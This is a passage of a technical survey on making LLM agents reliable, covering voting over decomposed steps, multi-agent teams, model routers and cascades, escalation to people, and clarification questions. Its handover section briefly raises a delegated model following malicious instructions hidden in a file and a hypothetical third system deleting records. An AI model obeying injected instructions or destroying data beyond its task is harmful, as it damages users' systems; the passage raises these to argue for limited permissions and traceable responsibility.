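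The formula for MAKER's chance of completing the whole task assumes that each correct answer competes with only one wrong alternative:

$$P(\text{success}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s/m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in each subtask, which is 1 in MAKER. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 99. A three-vote lead multiplies them by about 970,000, which leaves roughly one error in a million steps. The table applies the formula to the 1,000-step example and the 20-disk puzzle.

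| Required lead $k$ | 1,000 steps at 99% | 1,048,575 steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 90% | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99% |

Raising the required lead, $k$, by one vote divides the error rate by about 99, while the number of answers needed rises only in proportion to $k$. With $k = 3$, the 1,000-step task takes about 3,060 answers. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of answers grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99% of the time on this puzzle, so a lead of three was enough for the full run.

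The formula also shows how finely to split a task. Samples of a longer subtask agree less often, because a mistake at any step makes a sample differ. Voting on $m$-step subtasks therefore takes $1/p^{m-1}$ times as much compute as voting on single steps, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, ten-step subtasks take only about 9% more compute than single steps, hundred-step subtasks take 2.7 times as much, and complete 1,000-step answers take about 23,000 times as much. An agent with a low error rate can therefore use fairly large subtasks, at least if its accuracy per step doesn't fall as they get longer.

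### What MAKER assumes

The most important assumption is that errors in different answers to the same step are independent. Voting makes a step less reliable if the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 steps are easy, but on the remaining one the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote with $k = 3$ picks the right answer for that step only 23% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time, however reliable the other steps are.

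Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their uniform puzzle. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong on many more when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers improved average accuracy slightly, but the more important benefit was fewer shared errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

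MAKER also relies on a known decomposition. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model never has to work out how to solve the puzzle. The positions of the 20 disks are all the information required for the next call. A debugging session can't be summarized as briefly, because an observation that looked irrelevant an hour ago may turn out to explain the fault.

The voting rule also needs answers that a program can compare, which is easy for moves but hard for patches. The researchers suggest having a model judge whether answers are equivalent, but this would add a new source of error.

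Meyerson and colleagues accept the objection that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but say they chose the puzzle to study whether models can carry out a long plan reliably. The experiment shows that a small model can do so if someone provides the plan. In early tests, they also let models propose the splits, vote on them and vote on how to combine the results. They call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but these are still weak evidence for a coding agent.

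### When splitting pays

Most tasks are much shorter than a million steps, and many don't need to be formally split. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six approaches using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Three used a single call, in which the model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or planned and then solved the problem. The other three used separate calls, either to alternate between reasoning and acting or to write a plan and then carry out its parts. One of the planning methods allowed independent parts to run in parallel.

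| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning in one call | Best method with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 17% | 50% | 52% |
| Short Python functions | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| Stories that include answers to five trivia questions | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Questions that combine facts from several documents | 60% | 63% | 65% |

On maths, almost all of the gain came from letting the model reason before it answered. Reasoning models now do this by default, so an agent built on one has most of that benefit before it splits anything. Separate calls helped much more with the stories, where the model can look up each trivia answer independently and write the story afterwards. But on that task, the method that carried out its plan one part at a time used more than ten times as many tokens as any single-call method. The parallel version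 used about four times as many tokens as single-call methods.

Liu and colleagues then had a model choose an approach for each problem. A second prompt scored the answer, and the system tried another approach if the score was below 0.7. About 85% of the final answers came from single-call methods. On the Python problems, the system reached 88.6% accuracy using 846 tokens per problem. Starting with a random approach instead lowered accuracy to 87.2% and more than tripled the number of tokens. Removing the scoring step lowered accuracy to 86.0%. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so these differences in accuracy amount to two to four problems, and the reduction in tokens is the more convincing result.

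In Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of splitting a task depended on its length. They gave Llama 3 70B lists of words and asked it to join one letter from each. To use a similar amount of computation, the baselines could sample several answers and pick the most consistent. When the prompt included worked examples of this task, splitting began to outperform the baselines between 20 and 50 words. When it included only examples of other tasks, splitting did so between 10 and 20 words. In a harder exercise, where the model replaced each word with its length and then reversed the list, splitting began to outperform the baselines between five and seven words.

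The method beat the baseline but was still unreliable on long lists. With examples of other tasks, it got 93% of five-word lists right but only 11% of 90-word lists. The model split the lists correctly every time. At 90 words, it solved the smallest pieces correctly only 90% of the time and combined results correctly 81% of the time, and a long list requires many of these steps. A current model would probably write a line of code instead, but the same problem could appear in tasks where code can't combine the results.

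### Measuring how tightly a task is connected

Length is a crude guide to how easily a task can be split, because a long task made of unrelated pieces is easy to divide, while a short one can be impossible to separate. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) proposes a more exact measure. Its method, ACONIC, represents a task as a set of variables and constraints. In a scheduling task, for example, the variables are each person's location at each time, and one constraint is that nobody can attend two meetings at once.

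Suppose Alice needs to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are both free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. An agent that arranges the two meetings independently might schedule Charlie for the afternoon and leave no time for Bob. The two subtasks share a variable, Alice's time, so their solutions must be compatible.

ACONIC draws a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It then groups the variables into overlapping sets called bags and arranges the bags in a tree. For every constraint, at least one bag must contain all its variables, and all the bags that contain a given variable must be connected in the tree. If the solutions for neighbouring bags agree on their shared variables, they combine into a solution for the whole task.

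The treewidth of the graph is one less than the size of the largest bag when the variables are grouped to make that bag as small as possible. If each of ten variables constrains only the next, the treewidth is 1, and an agent can work through them two at a time. If all ten constrain one another, the treewidth is 9, and one bag must contain all ten, so the agent has to handle the whole task at once.

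The researchers tested ACONIC on logic puzzles written as stories. The baseline showed the model all of a puzzle's conditions at every step, while ACONIC showed it only those in the bag where its current answer broke a rule. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B. On a benchmark of database queries, a method that explores several lines of reasoning reached 50.7% accuracy, and splitting up the database's structure raised this to 56.1%.

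These gains came from better splits, because the puzzle experiment varied only which conditions the model saw. But the method needs an explicit list of constraints, and a task that has one is often solvable without a language model. The researchers say a standard constraint solver could handle the puzzles directly, and they acknowledge that many practical problems can't be fully described because of ambiguity and missing context. For the export bug, no agent could draw the graph before understanding the code, but it could still ask roughly how many decisions in one subtask would change if the answer to another changed.

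### Dividing the work among several agents

A single agent can work through its subtasks in order and remember everything it has seen. If it delegates them to separate agents, those agents can work in parallel, but each knows only its own work and what the others pass on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) reports a controlled comparison of these arrangements, later extended to 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and a matched budget of steps.

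The table shows the average success rates of a single agent and of a team in which one agent assigns the work and combines the results.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | 28% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing issues in code repositories | 52% | 51% |
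| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 62% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses operations, without waiting for the others. In PlanCraft, however, each move changes which moves are possible next. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the agents' messages used up steps that the team needed for crafting.

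Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. The table supports this only loosely. On the three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45%, extra agents produced a large gain on one, a loss on another and no change on the third. Above 45%, the coordinated team never outperforms the single agent, although a team whose agents talked directly to one another scored 66% on Workbench. Whether the parts are independent seems to explain the results better than the single agent's score does.

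Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held out of its training data, compared with 20% for random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would choose for a new kind of task. The full model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data, only slightly more than the 36% explained by a version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The coding results are also less certain than the others because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

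The study used teams of up to four agents. Larger teams may face further problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have attributed the limits of adding agents to redundant work, limited diversity and rising coordination overhead. For the export bug, a single agent is the sensible default because the coding results show no gain from a team, and today's models succeed on such tasks more often than the models in the study.

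### Tasks that resist splitting

One objection is that these methods work on tasks whose structure is already obvious, such as dividing a list of words in two. In research, design and difficult debugging, finding the right split may be the hard step, and the agent has done most of the work by the time it knows what the parts are. The long tasks that METR uses are hard to split because each fix reveals the next problem.

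Some evidence points the other way. Liu and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using one to plan how to solve a competition maths problem and another to carry out the plan. Using a larger model to carry out the plan improved accuracy much more than using a larger model to write it. They therefore recommend using the strong model for the parts and a cheaper one for the plan. But competition problems are short and follow familiar patterns, so the result may not hold for a fault that nobody has diagnosed.

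A second objection is that splitting a task removes context. The agent that reproduces the export bug may omit as unimportant the fact that the fault appeared only while another export was running, so the agent that writes the fix may never receive that detail. Nobody can write a perfect summary without knowing which details will matter later. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument about teams of agents, which have to compress their context into messages.

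Researchers studied the same question with people before language models could do such work. Ought, a research nonprofit, used the term factored cognition for the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small tasks that each require little knowledge of the whole. In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem in ten-minute turns, guided only by the notes earlier programmers had left. Ought's experiments did not settle whether this approach works for hard problems in general.

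Defenders of decomposition can reply that a poor result may come from a poor split, and that a better one might exist. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most important problems can be divided into steps small enough for a model to do reliably, but they leave open whether anyone could find such a division at a reasonable cost. The possibility of an undiscovered split makes the general claim hard to refute, but it doesn't help an agent that has to finish a task and can't find one.

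A more practical reply is to give each part more context. The agent writing the fix could receive the full record of how the fault was reproduced as well as the summary, and the agent combining the results could reopen any part. Both measures lose some of the effort saved by splitting the task, because each call has more to read and the parts are no longer independent. If every part needs the whole record, a single agent would do the job with less effort.

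An agent can also split off only the parts of a task that can be done separately. For the export bug, it could search for the cause in one continuous session, so that an odd detail from the first hour is still available in the third. Once it knows the cause, it could hand off the regression test and the check on the other two exports as separate subtasks, since each needs only a short description and the finished patch.

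## Escalating to a stronger model or a person

When one part of a task is beyond the agent, splitting off the other parts doesn't make that part easier. If the agent can't find the cause of the export bug, it can escalate to a stronger model or to the maintainer. The earlier cost comparison used a fixed 92% chance of success for the stronger model. In practice that chance varies by request, and a stronger model sometimes fails where the weaker one would have succeeded, so a system needs a rule for choosing which requests to escalate.

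### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has produced an answer. It predicts how well each model would handle the request, then sends the request to the one with the best balance of predicted quality and cost. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on maths problems worked this way.

A cascade starts with a cheap model and waits for its answer:

1. The cheap model answers the request.
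2. The system computes a score for the answer, such as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets that answer.
4. Otherwise the system sends the request to the next model and repeats the process. The last model's answer goes to the user whatever its score.

FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made cascades of language models popular. It called commercial models in order of increasing cost and stopped when a scorer rated an answer good enough. Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, both from 2024, are routers. Hybrid LLM was trained on differences in quality between a small and a large model's answers, and RouteLLM on people's preferences between answers.

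A router pays for one answer, but it has to choose without seeing one. A cascade has more information, but it pays for the cheap model every time. If the small model costs $c_s$ per request, the large one costs $c_l$, and the cascade escalates a share $r$ of requests, it costs less than always using the large model only when

$$r < 1 - \frac{c_s}{c_l}$$

If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of requests. If the small model costs half as much, the limit is 50%.

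### Rescue and harm

The obvious rule is to escalate when the small model is probably wrong. But escalation helps only if the large model is right, and it does damage if the large model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the small model is right on 70 of 100 requests and the large one on 85, in this pattern:

| Small model | Large model | Requests | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
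| Right | Right | 65 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Rescue |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Harm |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | None |

Suppose also that the operator can afford 20 calls to the large model. A perfect detector of the small model's errors would flag 30 requests. Escalating 20 of those at random would correct about 13 and bring accuracy to 83%. Escalating the hardest first would probably be worse, because the ten requests that neither model can answer would use up half the budget, and accuracy would reach only 80%. A detector that found the 20 errors the large model can correct would bring accuracy to 90%. This is better than using the large model alone, because the system would keep the small model's five correct answers to requests that the large model would get wrong.

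The quantity to estimate for each request $x$ is therefore the probability of a rescue minus the probability of harm:

$$G(x) = P(\text{rescue} \mid x) - P(\text{harm} \mid x) = q(x) - p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the chances that the small and the large model are right. The two expressions are equal because requests that both models get right count towards both $p$ and $q$ and cancel out. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring to an expert compares this same difference with the cost of asking.

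With a fixed number of escalations, the best policy is to escalate the requests with the highest expected gain, $G(x)$. If a chosen request has a lower expected gain than one left out, swapping them can't reduce expected accuracy, and repeating such swaps ends with the highest-ranked requests.

The small model's confidence is enough when ranking requests from least to most confident gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest $G(x)$. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) studies this question. Confidence suffices if, for instance, the large model is equally likely to be right on every request, since the gain then depends only on the small model. It can fail if the large model is a specialist, if some reference answers are wrong or arbitrary, or if the requests change after the operator sets the threshold.

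For example, suppose the small model fixes 40% of intermittent faults and the large one fixes 45%, while on bugs that involve an unfamiliar library the small model fixes 60% and the large one 90%. A confidence rule escalates the intermittent faults first and gains 5 fixes per 100 calls, whereas escalating the library bugs would gain 30.

In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small classifier to predict when escalation would correct a wrong answer (rescue) and another to predict when it would spoil a right one (harm), then ranked requests by the difference. Their September 2026 test used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, on 5,165 multiple-choice questions. They trained the classifiers on half the questions, using only the prompt's length, the benchmark's name and Qwen3-4B's output probabilities. On the other half, Qwen3-4B scored 61.8% and Qwen3-8B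 scored 68.9%. Escalating every question in that half would have corrected 12.4% of the answers and spoiled 5.3%.

| How the system ranked requests | Accuracy with 25% escalated | Accuracy with 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| Lowest confidence | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Predicted error by the small model | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Predicted rescue | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Predicted rescue minus harm | 67.6% | 69.4% |

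When it escalated 50% of questions, the full method scored slightly higher than the large model alone but took about 15% longer. It ran the small model on every question, at 12.8 milliseconds each, and the large model on half of them, at 19.6 milliseconds each. With this pair, a cascade saves time only if it escalates fewer than about 35% of requests.

The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. The paper reports that 69% of escalations were rescues when the system escalated a quarter of requests. That would be 17% of all requests, more than the 12.4% that escalation could rescue, so the accuracy results need replication.

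*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, May 2026) gives the idea more qualified support from a larger comparison. It tested nine scores for deciding when to escalate, using eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks of maths, knowledge and coding. Two of the scores came from predictors trained to estimate whether the current model was right, and two more came from predictors trained on the same inputs to estimate how much the next model would improve on it. Averaged over the benchmarks, predicting improvement instead of correctness raised the benefit of a two-model cascade from 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points with one set of inputs, and from 4.1 to 5.6 with the other. A score that needs no training data, based on how concentrated the model's word probabilities were, gave 5.5 points, so on these benchmarks predicting improvement did little more than bring the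 trained predictors level with it.

### How many models to use

Bouchard mainly asked whether a cascade should have more than two models. For each budget, Bouchard searched for the best sequence of models and thresholds, then measured the result on separate test questions. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark and the score. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

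A formula in the paper helps to explain why. Let $a_s$ and $a_l$ be the accuracies of the small and the large model. Let $A_s$ be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for predicting whether the small model is right, and $A_l$ the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting whether the large model is right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random is

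$$a_s(1-a_s)\left(A_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_l(1-a_l)\left(A_l - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the models with 70% and 85% accuracy and an $A_s$ of 0.8, the average gain is 6.3 points if the small model's confidence contains no information about the large model's success ($A_l$ = 0.5). If the confidence mostly reflects how hard the request is, it may predict the large model's success as well as the small model's. With $A_l$ at 0.8, the gain drops to 2.5 points, even though the confidence predicts the small model's errors as well as before.

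Bouchard checked this explanation with simulated confidence scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model to the cascade improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. When scores with the same AUROC also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the improvement disappeared, because the cascade kept escalating questions that the later models got wrong too.

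Two models are therefore a sensible default. An operator who uses more can tune the thresholds by comparing the accuracy gained per dollar at each one. If escalating slightly more often from the first model to the second adds more accuracy per dollar than doing the same from the second to the third, some of the budget should move to the first threshold. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and a pool of more specialised models might benefit more from a third.

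### Checking whether a signal is worth its cost

A score may seem informative only because it tracks how hard a question looks. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, October 2026) tested for this using a simplified form of semantic entropy. The small model answers a question ten times, a second program groups the answers by meaning, and the score rises as the answers spread over more groups.

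On artificial arithmetic problems, this signal detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. Ranking the problems by the number of digits and operations in the question, which requires no model, scored 0.84 and 0.83, so the ten samples added nothing useful.

Semantic entropy passed the same check on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. It detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87, while the number of calculation steps in the reference solution scored 0.65. A real router wouldn't have that number, because it comes from the answer. For predicting rescues, semantic entropy scored 0.73 and the number of steps 0.52, close to chance. Difficulty is a poor guide to rescues because both models solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest, so rescues tend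 to occur in the middle of the range.

The best setting escalated 56% of the 250 problems and got 52.8% of all 250 right. The small model alone got 37.2%, the large one 48.4%, and random escalation at the same rate 43.5%. Per 100 problems, these figures imply that the 56 escalations corrected about 18 wrong answers and made 2 right ones wrong. Even with a good signal, about 30 of the 56 went to problems that both models got wrong. Both models scored low for grade-school maths, possibly because the test cut answers off at 256 tokens, and allowing longer answers might change these proportions.

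The signal was also expensive. With $k$ samples from the small model, and a large model that costs $\gamma$ times as much per answer, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and 56% escalation, the router breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. Judging by model size, it costs about 12 times as much, so the router was 39% more expensive than calling the large model for everything. Five samples detected errors about as well as ten and brought the total below the large model's cost, with equal or better accuracy.

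Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend calculating, before building a router, how much more accurate a perfect one would be than the large model alone. This gain equals the share of requests that only the small model gets right, which was 8.8% on GSM8K but 2.1% on the artificial arithmetic. With a share as small as 2.1%, routing can still save money but can't improve accuracy much, whatever signal it uses.

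The team gave up on testing signals for PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, because neither Gemma model knew many of the answers. A more accurate router wouldn't have helped, and it wouldn't help with an obscure library's buffering rules if the stronger model has never seen them either.

### Escalating partway through an answer

A cascade normally waits for the small model to finish before deciding whether to escalate. Shaikh's method, described earlier, updates an estimate of success after every token and escalates as soon as the estimate is too low. In the August 2026 coding test, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 62% of the 257 short Python tasks and the larger one solved 81%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, and neither solved the other 43.

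The estimate was barely better than chance at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, but its AUROC rose to 0.76 by the end. Stopping early therefore means relying on a less accurate estimate, but it saves the tokens needed to finish an attempt that would probably fail. With the threshold at 50%, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average when the answer was 29% complete. It solved 75% of the tasks with about as many tokens as the small model used alone. Waiting for complete answers before escalating took 41% more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

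These totals count tokens from both models equally, which understates the cost of escalation. If cost per token is proportional to model size, a token from the larger model costs about 4.7 times as much. Escalating early then costs roughly 1.9 times as much as using the small model alone, and waiting costs roughly 2.9 times as much.

The estimate accumulated evidence over the whole answer. This mattered because, between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the model's uncertainty at a single step was sometimes lower on failures than on successes, so a rule that used only the latest step would have escalated the wrong tasks. Neither kind of rule works when the model is confidently wrong throughout. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures look like successes in a simulation, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help.

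### Guarantees for each stage

An operator may want a limit on errors that holds for future requests as well as on a test set. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, offer one in work dated November 2026. The operator sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of all requests for which the cascade accepts a wrong answer, and divides it among the stages. After fixing the thresholds, the operator runs the cascade on fresh requests with known answers. If stage $k$ accepts $m$ wrong answers out of $n$ requests, it passes when

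$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is its part of the limit. Adding 1 to both numbers treats the next request as if it were certain to be an error. On one benchmark, the first stage accepted 81 wrong answers out of 318 requests, which gives 25.7%, just under its limit of 26.3%. At most one stage can accept an answer to a given request, so the limits for the stages add up to the limit for the system. If any stage fails its check, the operator uses a fallback policy in place of the cascade.

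The guarantee limits errors as a share of all requests, not of the requests a stage accepts. If a stage accepts 10 requests out of 100 and gets 2 wrong, it contributes only 2%, but a user who receives one of its answers faces a 20% chance of error. Fallback answers never count as errors, even when they are wrong, so a system that failed every check and always used the fallback would satisfy the guarantee. The proof also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, which may no longer hold after the next product release.

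Passing the checks doesn't show that the cascade is a good choice either. The test used Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, and the main comparison set $\alpha$ at 45%, which would be far too loose for most purposes. On all three benchmarks, GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade. It scored 85% against 83% on general knowledge, 87% against 75% on grade-school maths, and 69% against 65% on everyday situations.

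### The router in GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. According to OpenAI's system card, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on measured correctness, how often users switched models by hand and which responses they preferred.

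A router should predict the difference in quality between two models' answers, and preferences between those answers are a fairly close measure of it. Manual switches between models are a weaker signal because users switch only when they notice a problem. If a user accepts a plausible but wrong patch, no switch is recorded, so the router doesn't learn to escalate similar tasks.

On the day after GPT-5's launch, the router failed for part of the day, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In December 2025, OpenAI turned off automatic switching for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. They got the fast model by default and could select the reasoning model. This removed the risk of a bad routing decision, but users had to judge which requests were too hard for the fast model, usually before seeing an answer.

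### Escalating to a person

The calculation of rescue and harm also applies to people. A maintainer who fixes 85% of bugs will sometimes replace an agent's good patch with a bad one, and some bugs will be too hard for both of them. The maintainer's errors may also be less independent of the agent's than they look. A maintainer who reads the agent's diagnosis first may accept it even when it is wrong, as the clinician in Huang and colleagues' example apparently did with most of a diagnostic system's mistakes. An agent seeking a second opinion could show the evidence before its own conclusion.

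Delays build up more quickly when problems are escalated to a person than to a larger model. Suppose a maintainer can handle eight escalated problems per working day on average, and the problems arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from escalation to answer is $1/(8 - \lambda)$ working days, where $\lambda$ is the number of problems that arrive per day. Increasing escalations by 25%, from 6 to 7.5 a day, therefore quadruples the average delay from half a day to two days. Urgent problems are delayed as much as trivial ones unless someone moves them up the queue.

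The maintainer may run out of attention before they run out of time, because checking a long record of an agent's reasoning and switching between unrelated problems are both tiring. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, where people who receive too many review requests start approving them without looking closely. They suggest letting routine, low-stakes work through without review, and asking the reviewer for a written justification when the agent is uncertain or the situation is new.

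If a person's attention is limited, the agent should escalate the problems with the highest expected gain per minute of that person's time. Wang and colleagues describe the same ranking for models whose costs vary between requests. A five-minute question that raises the chance of a correct fix by 20 points should come before an hour's investigation that raises it by 60, because the maintainer could answer twelve such questions in that hour.

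Reviewers may also get worse over time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when agents do all the routine work, people see only the hardest cases and lose the practice they need to solve them. They propose occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, which sacrifices some efficiency to preserve skill. An operator who measured a maintainer's success rate a year ago shouldn't assume it still holds.

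While it waits, the agent can do work that will be useful whatever the reply, such as writing the regression test for the export bug.

### What passes along with the task

A handover transfers context, permissions and responsibility, and any of these can be lost. Tomašev and colleagues address all three in their framework for delegation, an untested proposal that draws on research about human organisations.

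Context is the easiest thing to lose when escalating a task. In aviation and medicine, an experienced person may overestimate what a junior colleague knows and give incomplete instructions, which the colleague may be reluctant to question. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem between AI agents, partly because models tend to go along with whatever instructions they receive. An agent that has spent an hour in the repository could likewise leave out necessary details when it hands the export bug to a model that hasn't seen the code.

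Different models can't read each other's internal activations, so the handover has to be text. Shaikh proposes passing on the partial reasoning, the results of tool calls and any evidence found. The stronger model has to read all of it, which adds to the cost of escalating. Partial work may also mislead, since a stronger model that starts from a wrong diagnosis could spend its effort defending it. In Shaikh's coding test, the larger model started every task from scratch, so the results don't show whether partial work helps or hurts. It seems prudent to separate what the agent observed from what it concluded. A good note for the maintainer would contain:

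- the user's original words
- the steps that reproduce the missing row
- the fixes the agent tried, with their results
- what it hasn't checked
- the decision it needs from the maintainer

Sending more context also exposes more private information. If made-up rows reproduce the bug, the agent has no reason to send real customer records to another company's model.

An agent that hands over a subtask should usually grant fewer permissions than it has. Tomašev and colleagues propose granting only the access the subtask needs. For example, an agent that can edit the billing database could give a stronger model read-only access to the export table until the investigation ends. This limits the damage if the recipient makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions hidden in a file. But a model with too little access to run the export can't reproduce the bug, and may return a plausible patch that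 it has never tested.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace as the chain of delegation grows. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a data export, the assistant delegates the task to a coding agent, and the coding agent passes the database work to a third system, which deletes some records. The user didn't choose the third system and probably doesn't know it exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party be responsible for everything it accepted, including the work it passed on. The coding agent would be responsible to the assistant for the lost records and would seek compensation from the third system. Each party would also pass back a signed report on the work it had checked, so that an auditor could reconstruct who delegated what to whom.

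For long chains, they suggest fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An AI agent can't pay damages, so a company or an insurer would have to accept that liability. Stopping to ask takes some of the user's time, but the user learns that the task has moved to a system they didn't choose.

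Adding a person to the chain doesn't settle who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which a person has little real control over the outcome but takes the blame when it goes wrong. A maintainer is in that position if they receive forty patches an hour, have no time to run them and can't delay the release. Escalating to the maintainer only helps if they have the time and information to judge the patch and the authority to reject it.

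## Asking the user for clarification

Only the user knows whether they want blank rows in the file, so escalating the export bug can't settle that question. An agent has to notice that information is missing, judge whether the answer would change the result, choose a question the user can answer, and ask it early enough for the answer to be useful.

### Noticing that information is missing

Models recognise ambiguous questions somewhat better than chance, but they rarely ask about them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten GPT, Claude and Qwen models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses took the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one run the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.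 The table shows results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions where it asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

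Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity in a question without showing it. The second column of figures suggests that they detect it less reliably than this implies. GPT-4o also labelled most clear questions ambiguous, and the balanced accuracy of the ten models ranged from 51% to 62%, where 50% is chance. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4o labelled a question ambiguous would interrupt most users whose questions were clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it also did so on 5.4% of the clear questions, so its requests depended little on whether the question was ambiguous.

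When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, most models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%. An agent that reads a repository may have the same problem, because once it finds one plausible answer, it can miss that the user meant something else.

The experiment took place no later than May 2026, but most of the models tested were already old. (The text refers to Claude 3.5 models, while one results table lists 4.5 versions.) The prompt also included an instruction to answer the question, which discourages asking for clarification.

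Coding agents find many more gaps when the test calls for questions. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a loose one. GPT5-Coder asked about 66% of the missing requirements in its first reply and recovered 95% over a longer conversation with a scripted user. The average number of turns needed to recover a requirement ranged from 1.5 for GPT5-Coder to 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. But every problem had a gap, so the results don't show whether these agents would also ask questions when a request was clear.

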